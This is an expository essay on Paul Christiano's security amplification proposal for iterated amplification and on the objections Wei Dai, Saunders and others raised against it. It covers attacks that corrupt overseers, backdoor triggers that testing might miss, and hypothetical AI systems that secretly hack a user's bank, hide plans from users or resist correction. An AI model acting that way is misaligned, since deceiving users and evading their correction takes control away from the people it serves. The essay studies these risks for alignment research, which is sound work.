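The other test is about security. The experimenters choose a simple idea to stand in for the magic phrase, and see whether a person acting as the copies can make decisions without encountering it, even when an adversary writes the inputs. Participants must not be told the idea, because they would then avoid it deliberately, and the defence has to work against weaknesses nobody has identified. The experimenters could use a record of every message to check whether a participant had read the idea, but not whether the participant had thought of it, so the harder version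 of the magic phrase would need some other test.

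## Christiano's second argument: simple questions can be tested for safety

By April 2018, Christiano had published a second argument, in *Universality and security amplification*, that does not consider each kind of attack separately. It assumes that an attack on a careful overseer has to be fairly complicated. If the copies split every complicated question into questions simpler than any attack, no copy receives a working attack. The simple questions that remain may also be few enough for people to test.

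### The argument and its five conditions

Suppose there is a way to measure how complex a question is. Christiano writes k₀ for the complexity at which questions become too simple to split further, and kᴬ for the complexity of the simplest attack on a single overseer. He hopes that kᴬ is greater than k₀, so that the questions too simple to split are all safe. The copies can then keep splitting any question of complexity kᴬ or more until every piece falls below kᴬ. A group that works this way is harder to attack than any of its members, and the step can be repeated with groups made of groups.

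Suppose, for illustration, that the simplest attack on one overseer has a complexity of 40 bits, and that splitting a question makes each piece at least 5 bits simpler. A 42-bit attack that would corrupt a lone overseer then reaches the copies in pieces of at most 37 bits, which are safe. An attacker now needs at least 45 bits to corrupt any copy, and at least 50 after a second round. Each extra bit doubles the number of random questions someone would expect to try before finding an attack, so adding 5 bits makes the search 32 times longer with each round. Christiano had asked for this kind of multiplying growth in 2016.

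The same reasoning would make the group immune to every attack if copies could keep splitting without limit, but every run has a budget. Christiano claimed only that the simplest attack becomes more complex with each round, until no attack of feasible complexity remains.

For the argument to work, he wrote, somebody has to provide five things:

1. a procedure for breaking questions down;
2. a suitable definition of complexity;
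3. an argument that the procedure breaks every question above k₀ into strictly simpler pieces;
4. an argument that every question below k₀ is safe;
5. an argument that the group behaves corrigibly as long as all its members do.

Meta-execution is the procedure, and Christiano treated whether a group of safe members is itself safe as a separate open problem. The remaining parts of the argument are the definition, the splitting of questions, and the safety of the simplest questions.

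### Measuring the complexity of a question

Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He first picks a strategy at random from all the strategies for choosing questions that are "not-actively-evil". He might type a random string, or ask about an event in his own life. He might also arrange all possible questions in a hierarchy and flip a coin at each level to decide where to go next. If µ(Q) is the probability that this whole process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

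k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, so a question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits.

The measure therefore depends on a question's rarity rather than its length. "What is the meaning of the sentence with list of words [X]?" is fairly long, but it is simple because it comes up whenever copies interpret a text. A message of eight random letters is short, but even a process that produced only eight-letter strings would produce that particular one about once in 209 billion draws, which is about 38 bits. The restriction to well-meaning strategies also matters, because if µ included people trying to corrupt the overseer, their best attacks would come up often and count as simple.

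One of the strategies, which Christiano uses about half the time, is to draw a random question using the whole process, work out how copies would answer it, and pick one of the subquestions that arise along the way. The measure therefore covers the questions that copies ask each other as well as those from outside.

An attacker may choose among many questions. If η(Q) is the probability that the attacker sends Q, Christiano defines the complexity of the attacker's behaviour as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all questions. Suppose an attacker chooses evenly among 1,024 questions of 30 bits each. The attacker sends each question with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and the random process produces it with probability 2⁻³⁰. The ratio is 2²⁰, so the complexity is 20 bits.

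Under this definition, an attacker with k bits of selection can make any outcome at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it is under µ. If one random question in a trillion is an attack, an attacker with 10 bits of selection succeeds at most about once in a billion tries. Christiano thought it might be more useful to ignore a small share of the attacker's behaviour when measuring selection, since otherwise one highly unusual question that the attacker almost never sends could determine the result.

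### When splitting makes a question simpler

Suppose a copy working on a question Q asks a subquestion Q′. Q′ is simpler than Q only if the random process is more likely to produce Q′ than Q. Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?", which a copy could ask while working out whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Anyone who sees only the subquestion cannot tell which larger question it came from.

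Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the parent questions that lead to Q′, and suppose each parent has N subquestions. Half the time, the random process draws a question and then picks one of its subquestions. It draws the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ) and then picks Q′ with probability 1/N. Adding up the parents, and allowing for the other strategies that might also produce Q′, gives

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

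If N is 16, the sum is divided by 32. With 32 equally likely parents, the bound guarantees that Q′ is more likely than each parent, but not by how much. With 1,024 equally likely parents, Q′ is more than 32 times as likely as each parent, and its complexity is at least 5 bits lower. In general, each subquestion has to leave out more information about its parent than splitting adds to the complexity bound. Splitting adds 5 bits for 16 subquestions and about 11 bits for 1,000, so each part has to leave out more when a question is divided into more parts.

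Christiano thought the real situation was better than the bound suggests. An attacker who varies the question increases the number of possible parent questions. Some subquestions are also so simple that the random process would often produce them without starting from a larger question.

The bound helps much less when a piece contains the whole attack. Suppose a user's request contains a page of argument that corrupts anyone who reads it, and a copy splits off the subquestion "what does this page claim?" with the whole page in view. Hardly any other question would contain that page, so the sum over parents is about equal to µ(Q), and for N = 16 the bound guarantees only that µ(Q′) is more than µ(Q)/32. The piece could be almost 5 bits more complex than the original request. A well-meaning random process would rarely write such a page directly, either. If many requests quote the same page,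 splitting can remove only the text around it.

The copies therefore have to split up the attack itself, as they do when they pass a list of words behind a pointer. A piece containing only the word "undisciplined" could come from an enormous number of sentences, so the bound guarantees a large reduction. The bound does not show that the copies can always split the attack this finely and still answer the question. It also covers only the subquestions that copies send out, and the answers they get back could also contain an attack.

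Christiano wrote of his measure, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use", but he expected that researchers could improve on it. He thought a better version would need the links from subquestions to questions to form a "small set expander", a network in which every small group of points has many links leading out of it. Then no small family of strange questions could keep breaking down only into its own members. An attack that survives splitting would be such a family, since each of its subquestions leads back to the same few parent questions.

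### Testing the simplest questions

If splitting works, the remaining task is to show that the overseer is safe on the simple questions that splitting produces. Christiano proposed testing this by brute force. The overseer would be a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues had briefed on every problem they could think of, and testers would search for simple questions that corrupt this person.

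A tester who produces a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten testers would need about fifty years to reach 100 million. But Christiano expected testers who deliberately looked for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random drawing would. If the factor is 50, ten testers could match a test of 100 million random questions in one year. They could do this while collecting training data, and if they found an attack, he suspected they could strengthen the overseer against it.

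Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He did not know where in between attacks would begin to appear. These are one person's intuitions, and testing can check only the lower end of the range. Ten people would need 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰ questions, even if deliberate searching were 1,000 times as effective as random drawing.

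A test at the lower end that found no attacks would support a slightly weaker claim than 27 bits. A question with a probability of one in 100 million has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 million draws. If no attack appears, the testers can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about three in 100 million random questions, which would mean that no single attack is simpler than about 25 bits. The testers would also have to recognise every failure, which is hard if a corrupted overseer goes on acting cooperative.

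Testing would be faster with a model in the overseer's place. A thousand copies that each answer one question a second would finish 100 million questions in 28 hours, but a trillion questions, which is still only about 40 bits, would take them about 32 years. A test of this size would almost certainly include the trigger for a backdoor like those discussed earlier if the trigger were a single token, which has about 17 bits in a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens. The test would probably miss a trigger of three arbitrary tokens, which has about 50 bits.

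### How little the overseer can read

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) worked out what Christiano's numbers would mean for a person in the overseer's role. He calls this person a "low-bandwidth overseer", who may process only inputs from a finite set. The set has to include the answers from other copies as well as the original question. Everything else has to stay behind pointers. A high-bandwidth overseer may read as much as time allows.

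Saunders treats 10⁸ and 10³⁰ as the number of different inputs in the set, while Christiano was counting random draws. The two are related because probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so at most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of one in 10⁸ or more. The table gives Saunders's conversions and the number of bits each pixel, letter or word uses.

| Kind of input | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs | Bits per unit |
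|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 | 4.7 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 | 13.3 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 | 2.6 |

The figure for English text looks too high. At 2.6 bits a word, guessing the next word from the text so far would be about as easy as guessing among six equally likely words. Real text is more predictable than words in random order, but probably not by that much. The figure makes more sense as a count of letters, since 10 to 38 letters of ordinary English come to roughly two to eight words, close to the two to seven that Saunders gives for words in any order. The overseer could then read a short phrase, but not a 38-word paragraph.

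A set chosen by Christiano's measure could include some long questions that come up constantly and leave out short, strange ones, so it would not consist of all inputs up to a certain length. Christiano's example of a safe input, "something you design for the present", has six words. Specifying six arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 80 bits, well beyond what testers could cover. This phrase is more common than six arbitrary words, but whether it is common enough to be in the set depends on µ, which nobody can calculate exactly.

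### Replacing the overseer with a table

If the set of inputs is finite, developers could in principle have a person respond to every input in advance and store the answers. A program could then look up each answer without the person. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of such a lookup table could do some task should also doubt that many copies of a low-bandwidth overseer could.

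At 30 seconds an entry, a table of 10⁸ answers would take one person about 500 years, so a large organisation could produce it. Nobody could fill in a table of 10³⁰ entries, but the comparison still holds, because the same inputs would determine the person's answers. The entry for a follow-up question would have to include the conversation so far, or the agent's memory would let in information that the table does not cover. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) pointed out that if a person's answers vary, developers would have to give the person each input several times. Christiano's defence against magic phrases needs this variation, since a table with one fixed answer per entry could not vary its wording at random.

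The table also makes preparation easier. In the same discussion, Saunders argued that a community of AI researchers could spend a long time working out how the overseer should respond to each kind of input, and train the overseer accordingly. Whether someone with 15 minutes would spot an ambiguity in a request was therefore not the relevant question, in Saunders's view.

Wei Dai, who debated the scheme with Christiano at length, asked why anyone would then need a person. He argued that people who follow detailed instructions on tiny inputs are working as "human transistors", so developers could write the instructions as an ordinary program. Christiano replied that people's responses to small inputs can still express much more than programmers can write by hand. He gave more weight to another advantage: if developers found a program that reasons well but takes exponentially long to run, iterated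 amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. Christiano thus accepted that the person is optional, so the case for the scheme depends on whether a set of simple responses, from people or from a program, is enough to build good reasoning.

### What a universal core would have to do

Christiano described the restricted overseer as "impoverished", able to answer only the billion or so most common questions. He was willing to accept that such an overseer would lose much of what the person knows. But he needed it to remain "universal", meaning that a large enough group of copies could become arbitrarily capable. The group might not know French, for example, but it would have to be able to work out how to use a dictionary or a translator safely.

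This demands more than the ability to carry out any computation. Workers who imitate a Turing machine can do that, and a very small lookup table could replace them, but somebody has to give them a program to follow. A universal overseer has to work out what to do without such a program, and stay corrigible while doing so.

Christiano later tried to make the idea more precise in *Towards formalizing universality*. He defines "ascription universality", which is meant to capture the property of a question-answering system being better informed than any particular simpler computation. This matters for oversight because a model may use information that its overseer cannot obtain, without the overseer noticing. Christiano believed that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH, the idealised tree of humans, has this property.

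If the restricted overseer is universal, the questions below k₀ and their answers form what Christiano calls a "core" for reasoning. A very large core must exist if people are universal, since it could contain every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. A small one is much harder to find. The core has to be large enough to support any kind of reasoning and small enough that none of its questions is an attack. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is greater than k₀, which would mean that some core meets both requirements. He estimated where attacks might begin, but not how many questions a universal core needs.

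Christiano didn't expect the core to be highly competent from the start. In his exchange with Wei Dai, he hoped for a core that "increases in competence as it is amplified", including at modelling the user and noticing ambiguities. He also hoped it would never start optimising for something that would undermine the user's control. The core might need many rounds of amplification, and information from the outside world, before it became good at modelling the user and noticing ambiguities. So if small groups performed badly in early tests, that wouldn't settle whether large ones would too.

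Christiano thought that if amplification worked, there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit core that researchers understood, and otherwise it would use a messy one learned from people. An explicit core would be easier to analyse and could make the trained model easier to verify. He thought research in the style of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of reasoning and decision-making, was most likely to contribute by finding such a core. He expected the core to contain a method that copies could use to answer questions like "what is the right decision theory to use?", rather than the answers themselves.

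Saunders took this as a reason for caution. Before training could begin, researchers would have to understand how people settle philosophical questions well enough to reproduce the process with lookup tables. A commenter on his essay suggested that a team of high-bandwidth overseers could build the core instead. Another participant objected that if some input had corrupted this team, its core might carry the same input and corrupt the people who checked it. The reply was that a tree of 10²⁰ copies might be likely to fail while one of 10¹⁵ was still safe and large enough to find a good core. Those sizes were illustrative, and the plan works only if the high-bandwidth team can find the core before the team is large enough to become corrupted.

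## The objection that small pieces lose what the overseer knows

Christiano's second argument is that limiting how much an overseer reads at a time helps protect it. In 2018, Wei Dai objected that this limit would also remove much of the judgment that makes a person useful as an overseer. People know many things they can't put into words, and they can often use this tacit knowledge only when they see a situation as a whole. Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that understanding what a user wants, and staying helpful and correctable, may depend on this knowledge.

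### A skill that needs whole sentences

Wei Dai gives the analogy of someone who has learned to translate by reading many English phrases alongside their French versions. This person has learned a model of how English phrases map to French ones, but the model exists only as connections in the brain. The person can use it only by reading a phrase and seeing which translation comes to mind. Christiano grants in *Universality and security amplification* that such a person has no hope of breaking the task down.

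Splitting a sentence into words can lose the meaning of an idiom. The French "Il a pris la mouche" literally means "he took the fly", but a bilingual reader knows at once that it means he took offence. A copy that receives only "mouche" will correctly reply that the word means a fly. Other copies could still catch the idiom by looking up longer phrases in a database. They would have more trouble with things that no database records, such as whether this speaker is teasing or angry, which a good translator can often hear without being able to explain how.

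Christiano accepts the loss and proposes to "go on breaking tasks down anyway". He expects translations to be worse because no translator looks at a whole sentence.

A group that can't produce an answer may still be able to check one. Alex Zhu explores this difference in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) through the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for sudden insights. Ramanujan was asked about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. He had to find the house for which the numbers to its left and the numbers to its right have the same sum. He replied with a continued fraction, a nested expression that solved the whole class of problems. He explained only that he had known the answer was a continued fraction, and that it then came to his mind.

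One solution is house 204 on a street of 288, where the house numbers below 204 and those above it each add up to 20,706. Copies that each add two numbers could confirm this easily. Zhu agrees that step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, but sees no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. Zhu therefore doubts that HCH, the idealised tree of humans, would be better informed than an AI that proved theorems in Ramanujan's way, as Christiano's ascription universality requires. One commenter guessed that the tree would have to work out how the AI reasons, which might take far more computation than the AI uses. Another suggested rejecting any computation that the tree can't understand within a fixed budget. That rule would be cautious, but anyone who followed it would have to do without the AI's theorems.

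### From translation to judgment

Christiano had discussed the loss mainly as a loss of competence. Wei Dai pointed out that a copy dividing a request into smaller tasks also has to understand what the request means and divide it in a way that helps the user and keeps the user in control. He thought people rely on tacit knowledge for both.

Ambiguity is the main difficulty in understanding. Someone who knows a language only shallowly often doesn't notice that a sentence has two readings, so has no reason to ask which one the speaker meant. Wei Dai expected the restricted overseer to be too literal and to misread requests without realising it. He chose the sentence about the undisciplined children to test this, and Christiano's copies would have needed a much deeper search to find its second reading.

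Wei Dai described what he seems to do when he tries to be corrigible. He builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about that person and about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. He then looks for an action that balances the request as worded, the user's morals and values and, most importantly, the user's control. He can't fully inspect his general expectations about people, how he forms the picture, or how he weighs each consideration, and he might lose much of this if he had to work in small pieces.

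If Wei Dai is right, the problem extends well beyond bad translations. Christiano's defences rely on copies that write considerate messages, notice when something looks wrong and divide tasks in the user's interest. Showing the copies less protects them, but it could also leave them unable to do these things well.

In the comments, the forum user zhukeepa gave an everyday example of such knowledge. An awkward friend goes on dates and reads clever replies from slips of paper. It is easy to convince the friend to stop, but much harder to explain what is wrong with it in a way that prevents the next similar mistake. Christiano replied that such examples may show how much people know implicitly, but that an AI doesn't necessarily need to represent the world as humans do to be safe.

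### Mistakes about the user and acts against the user

Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know that this is against the user's morals. Wei Dai gave this as an example of a failure that is hard to avoid when the work is split into small pieces.

Christiano regarded the hack as a mistake about what the user wanted, not as incorrigible behavior, and he thought no design could prevent every such mistake. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways of asking for feedback and keeping people informed. Those failures require the AI to do something actively wrong, so Christiano thought developers had a much better chance of preventing them.

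He described three goals: to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, to find out whether doing so creates a "basin of attraction", and to make the AI competent enough to start inside it. A basin of attraction is a range of starting points from which a system moves towards good outcomes, as Christiano hopes a corrigible agent will by correcting its own small errors. He thought developers could probably prevent mistakes like the bank hack, and that one such mistake would not be severe enough to push an AI out of the basin.

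Wei Dai acknowledged misunderstanding how Christiano used the word "corrigible". But he noted that Christiano's description included helping people make better decisions and clarify their preferences, which seems to require a nearly human ability to understand them. Christiano answered that he had meant helping to the best of the AI's abilities, with no minimum standard. He called Wei Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

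Christiano's definition of corrigibility separates bad intentions from poor understanding, but it also makes corrigibility a weaker guarantee, because an AI that tries its best but regularly misunderstands people would still count as corrigible. Wei Dai argued that such an AI would have to refuse every request that depends on understanding the user, or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano thought it would not necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, since many things besides understanding the user affect how dangerous an assistant is.

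He also thought that an AI could recognise most of the most serious decisions by simple signs, such as whether they are irreversible or use a lot of resources. For example, it takes little wisdom to see that an agreement binding all of one's future behaviour is important, even if it takes a lot to judge the agreement itself. These signs should help with dramatic choices. They are less useful when an ordinary request has a natural but wrong interpretation and the resulting action looks normal.

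Copies can also turn against the user without any of them intending to. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group that asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. If the description is slightly wrong, the behaviour that fits it best may include stopping the user from correcting it, even though both questions seem harmless.

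Christiano recommended asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to learn more about them. In the discussion with Wei Dai, he applied the same idea to making toast. Copies should consider the advantages and risks of a method while they devise it, rather than ask only for the fastest way to make toast. If a copy planning backwards from a goal reaches a step that would prevent a "meddlesome human" from stopping it, it should notice that the step is bad.

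For this, according to Christiano, the person in the overseer's role needs both good sense and an understanding of what kinds of optimisation lead to incorrigible behaviour, which he expected to require further theoretical progress. So even his narrower version of corrigibility depends on skill in dividing questions. The copies also have to see enough of a plan to recognise a bad step, and a copy that handles only a pointer to the step may not know what the step is for.

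*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) argued that if an AI can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, there is no such thing as corrigible behaviour. Christiano agreed in the comments that nobody had yet defined a useful concept of corrigibility, and added that researchers had no training method they believed would ensure it.

William Saunders, whose work on the restricted overseer was described earlier, tried to split corrigibility into two kinds. A system has "intent corrigibility" if it never deliberately aims at bad outcomes, and "consequence corrigibility" if its actions actually leave people in control. He thought overseers who see more could be competent but might lack intent corrigibility, while highly restricted ones could have good intent but be too incompetent to produce good consequences. He was unsure whether any level of restriction in between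 would provide enough of both.

Saunders disagreed with Christiano about the bank hack. He saw it as a failure of intent, because the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and then optimised for it too hard. If he is right, an overseer could provide some of the protection without knowing much about the user. It could learn the general lesson that pursuing an approximate goal too hard is dangerous, and could ask the user before acting.

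### Learning the missing judgment from other people

Christiano expected the restricted overseer to use outside sources, such as dictionaries, collections of text and human experts, to make up for some of its losses. The system could save what it learned to its memory. He argued that this memory could hold knowledge as rich as anything the agent might have learned in training.

Wei Dai saw two problems with applying this to judgment. The first is that the restricted copies seem to contribute little. If they only follow literal instructions and the useful knowledge comes from texts and experts, developers might as well train an ordinary model on those sources directly.

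Wei Dai's second problem is how to question the experts. If the system gives an expert large pieces, it may corrupt the expert and then learn a corrupted idea of what being helpful means. If it gives only small pieces, it can't use the expert's tacit knowledge, just as it couldn't use the original overseer's. He concluded that he saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

A commenter asked why the size of the pieces should be the main issue in corrupting an outside expert, and at what size the danger begins. The answer probably depends on who wrote the material. An expert can translate thousands of ordinary French sentences without much risk, and the system can learn from the translations. The problem is hardest when the sentence to be translated may itself be an attack, because someone has to read the whole sentence to apply the full skill. Books and recordings avoid part of the problem,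 since the system's questions can't corrupt people who have already finished writing or speaking. But the copies still have to read or listen to this material in pieces small enough to be safe.

Christiano had conceded that using outside information means weighing its benefits against its risks, and that his proposal doesn't eliminate this problem. He claimed only that it might isolate the problem from the agent's training. That would be a real advantage, because a corrupted overseer would pass its faults directly to the model in training, while the copies can treat a corrupted expert's advice as one piece of evidence and compare it with other advice. But the copies would still have to decide which experts to trust, and that takes some of the judgment they are trying to acquire.

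### Whether the person adds anything

Wei Dai's "human transistor" point is that a program could replace the restricted overseer. This follows from the loss of tacit knowledge, because people who see only tiny inputs can't use their natural ability to understand others. Any training in spotting ambiguous requests would have to consist of rules for them to carry out. Christiano replied that such people can still express more than hand-written code, and much of the exchange that followed tested that claim.

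Wei Dai asked for an instruction that a person could follow on small inputs but that programmers could not easily turn into code. Saunders suggested telling the person to list the possible meanings of a word and then ask how the sentence would read under each one. A program could do this with a dictionary, but in a world without dictionaries, preparing a person would take much less effort than writing a dictionary. Wei Dai answered that dictionaries exist and aren't very expensive to make.

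Christiano then extended the example from single words to grammatical phrases of up to ten words. This is a stronger case because a person can interpret any such phrase in seconds, but there are too many to list by hand. If each word could be followed by only 50 others, there would be 50⁹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, ten-word phrases starting with any given word. But the example also gives up much of the security margin, since ten words is more than the roughly two to eight that the restricted overseer could read under Christiano's numbers, except where the phrase is very common. The person contributes most on the larger pieces, which are also the ones testers can't check exhaustively.

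Wei Dai next considered a human translator who is better than the best machine translator of the time. He knew only one way for copies of this person to match the machine while working in small pieces. Each copy would act as a "human neuron", imitating one part of the machine's neural network and ignoring everything the person knows about language. Christiano thought the copies could instead work out the text's meaning and then express it in the other language. Their descriptions of meaning would become richer as amplification continued, and would include connotations. He said he was optimistic because he had tried to break down many tasks that seemed hard to divide and had rarely felt stuck.

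Wei Dai argued that even if the method works, its steps may be harder for a model to learn than the original task. In 2018, machines could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but they could not learn enough linguistics to rebuild translation from its principles. Language models can now both translate and discuss grammar, so this example is weaker than it was. In his other example, predicting a property of a molecule, copies that reason from first principles may have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, while an ordinary model only has to learn a pattern in the measurements.

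Christiano agreed that the subtasks must not be much harder to learn than the task itself. He replied that the copies can look for whatever pattern lets the ordinary model make its prediction, so they don't have to simulate anything. They may sometimes find a rule that works without anyone being able to see why. Such a rule would restore some of the lost ability without the copies understanding it, and Christiano accepted that it would need its own safety argument.

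### Finding and repairing mistakes

Any overseer will make mistakes, and Wei Dai asked how a system built from small pieces would find and correct them. If a customer sends back a batch of badly translated sentences, an ordinary neural network can be corrected using backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error. Training then adjusts all the connections. Wei Dai asked what would replace this process in meta-execution.

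Saunders first suggested running the same question several times with different methods or random choices. This can catch occasional slips, but Saunders conceded that random variation would not help if every copy misunderstood the same word or if linguists as a whole were wrong about some concept.

He then proposed tracing an error backwards. The system would start from an answer that it knows to be wrong, ask how each subanswer should have been different, and repeat this down the tree. His example was a robot that breaks a vase:

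1. A copy searches the system's store of knowledge for facts about the vase and finds nothing, so the robot handles it carelessly.
2. The vase breaks, and the system receives negative feedback.
3. Other copies work out that the decision would have been better if the store had contained the fact that vases break, and they add it.
4. The next time, the search finds the fact and the robot takes more care.

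Saunders thought that one pass backwards through the tree would take about as long as the original run. The time needed could grow quickly if copies had to try combinations of corrections, since 20 subanswers that may each be right or wrong allow 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. He hoped that copies who understood each step could rule out most of them.

The vase is an easy case because one short sentence supplies the missing knowledge. Wei Dai described a harder one, in which the system has to choose between two meanings of an ambiguous sentence. One large tree of questions estimates how likely the first meaning is in context, and another does the same for the second. If the system chooses wrongly, the error may be anywhere in either tree, or many small judgments may all have been slightly off. A programmer fixing translation software would use a feel for the language to tell whether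 an intermediate result makes sense. The copies have lost that feel, so they can't find their own errors this way.

Christiano expected to add each failure to a record of experience and rely on the process that makes decisions from that record, rather than repair the tree in this way. He wanted the system to make fewer errors than an AI trained by ordinary trial and error, rather than correct them as such an AI would. When Wei Dai asked how the system would find a good process, Christiano said it would need some trial and error. But he also warned that searching for trees of questions that happen to work well brings back "all the normal problems" of machine learning. He didn't explain how to get the benefits of such a search without its risks.

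A system that can't repair a mistake could still limit the harm if it knows when to stop and ask. Christiano pointed out that it could admit ignorance or hand a problem to some other process. Wei Dai doubted that an overseer with an improvised way of learning what people value would know the limits of its abilities. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors may be hard, but he saw no reason to expect a simple, systematic fault such as overconfidence. Ambiguous requests are one reason to expect overconfidence, because an overseer that never notices the second reading of a sentence will be confident in the first and will be wrong whenever the user meant the second.

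## The objection that the attack survives division

Christiano's second argument works only if a group of copies behaves well whenever all its members do, and he left that condition as an open problem. Even if splitting an attack protects every copy, the group may still give a harmful answer, because some harm comes from how the pieces combine.

### An argument that convinces at every level

Christiano proposed that copies judge a persuasive argument from its outline instead of reading it. This fails if the outline also persuades them. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces one copy and whose evaluation by that copy looks sound to a second copy reading a summary of the evaluation. A third copy might approve the second copy's review after reading a summary of it, and so on without end. Christiano calls such an argument a fixed point, the mathematical term for something an operation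 leaves unchanged.

He accepted that a fixed point would cap the security gained. If security starts at 40 bits and rises by 5 each round, a fixed-point argument of 60 bits stops it from rising after four rounds, because the same argument works equally well against every later version of the group.

But Christiano was unsure whether such an argument would count as an attack. If people study exactly how an argument persuaded them and still think it should have persuaded them, the argument seems to be "convincing for endorsed reasons". He could imagine a plainly wrong argument with this property but struggled to construct a plausible example.

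Examples are easier to find for a less careful overseer. People who believe in the gambler's fallacy think that a fair coin that has landed heads five times is more likely to land tails next. Hiding the coin behind a pointer wouldn't help them, since they also accept the abstract step "[x] has not happened for a while, so [x] is more likely". They would also approve a report that another copy had reasoned this way, so the argument is a fixed point for them even though it is wrong.

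A few hundred coin tosses would expose the error, so outside evidence can correct a shared belief that the group would keep approving if it only inspected its own reasoning. A careful overseer's false principles would be subtler and harder to test, and every copy would share them. Approval at every level shows that an argument fits the overseer's own standards of reasoning, which is good evidence for the argument only if those standards are sound.

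### Harmless questions that produce a harmful plan

Copies can also produce a harmful plan without an attacker. In Christiano's example, a group does this by asking what the user wants and then asking which behaviour best fits the answer.

A small calculation shows why such a group may resist correction. Suppose its description of the user's values, V, has a 90% chance of being right about a plan. The user gains 10 from the plan if V is right and loses 100 if V is wrong. Checking with the user first reduces the value by 1. According to V, acting at once is worth 10 and checking first is worth 9, so acting without checking is best. Under V, it is also a loss if the user stops the plan.

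An agent that allows for V being wrong reaches the opposite conclusion. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. Checking first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, because the agent drops the plan if the user objects.

In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, William Saunders suggested that the danger comes from using a better model of the user for the second question than for the first. The system would then pursue a rough version of the user's values, but understand the user well enough to foresee an objection and could decide to hide what it was doing. Saunders asked whether the two questions would be acceptable if both used the same model, or if the system optimised only mildly. Christiano thought they would not, because asking which behaviour is best according to a set of values would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model and very mild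 optimisation.

Christiano's alternative wording treats V as only a best guess. Wei Dai had assumed that the original description of the user's values would already include uncertainty. Christiano replied that uncertainty isn't enough. He said the copies also have to remember that V is supposed to describe this user's values, so they can recognize evidence about V, such as the user's objections.

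The new wording fixes one question, but every later question on the way to a plan also has to preserve the user's control. Christiano wrote of carrying this concern through all the optimisation, "I'm not sure, it looks doable to me". He expected that doing so would require a larger tree of copies to reach the same performance, and he admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

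Wei Dai asked how an overseer could count as aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want, if the AI built from its copies was not aligned. Christiano answered that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", just as a person with good intentions can carry out a long computation that turns out to have bad aims. He hoped to show that each round of amplification preserves alignment, but said that the argument wasn't trivial. If alignment alone doesn't carry over between rounds, developers would have to require the starting agent to have another property or change how amplification combines the copies.

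It is also harder to keep the pieces small if copies must consider the user's control, because they then need to know what each step is for. Adding that context makes the question more complex, and complex questions are the ones that may contain an attack.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a general complaint that applies here. He wrote that Christiano's replies answered some of his questions but seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that he could not see a single concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked.

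Yudkowsky also doubted that a long chain of small steps could reach a safe AI if nobody could build one directly. In a forum exchange, Christiano agreed that any safe method of amplification could probably also be used to build a safe AI directly, though it would need a great deal of computation. He called this a "great reason to think that amplification will be hard". He found it tricky to combine agents into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible optimisation, and could see why someone might think this was the whole problem. He guessed that it accounted for half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, and that the other half was about whether ordinary training methods could ever guarantee good behaviour in the worst case.

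### Patterns that spread among the copies

Christiano also worried about patterns of behaviour that pass from copy to copy in a group. Some will spread better than others for reasons unrelated to truth or usefulness. For example, a message may happen to be worded so that readers repeat it. A large group then selects for whatever spreads best, much as evolution does. He feared that the surviving patterns might become powerful and incorrigible, and steer the group towards ends that none of its members chose.

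A pattern needs only a slight advantage to spread. If each copy that picks it up passes it on to 1.1 others on average, a single case leads to nearly 14,000 new cases at the hundredth step. If the average is 0.9, the pattern almost certainly dies out. Testers who watched one copy at a time would struggle to tell these rates apart. An extreme case is the brainwashing "universal answer" that cousin_it imagined.

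Pointers give only partial protection against this. A copy that leaves a message closed can't pick up the pattern inside, but it can still pass the pointer to another copy that opens the message.

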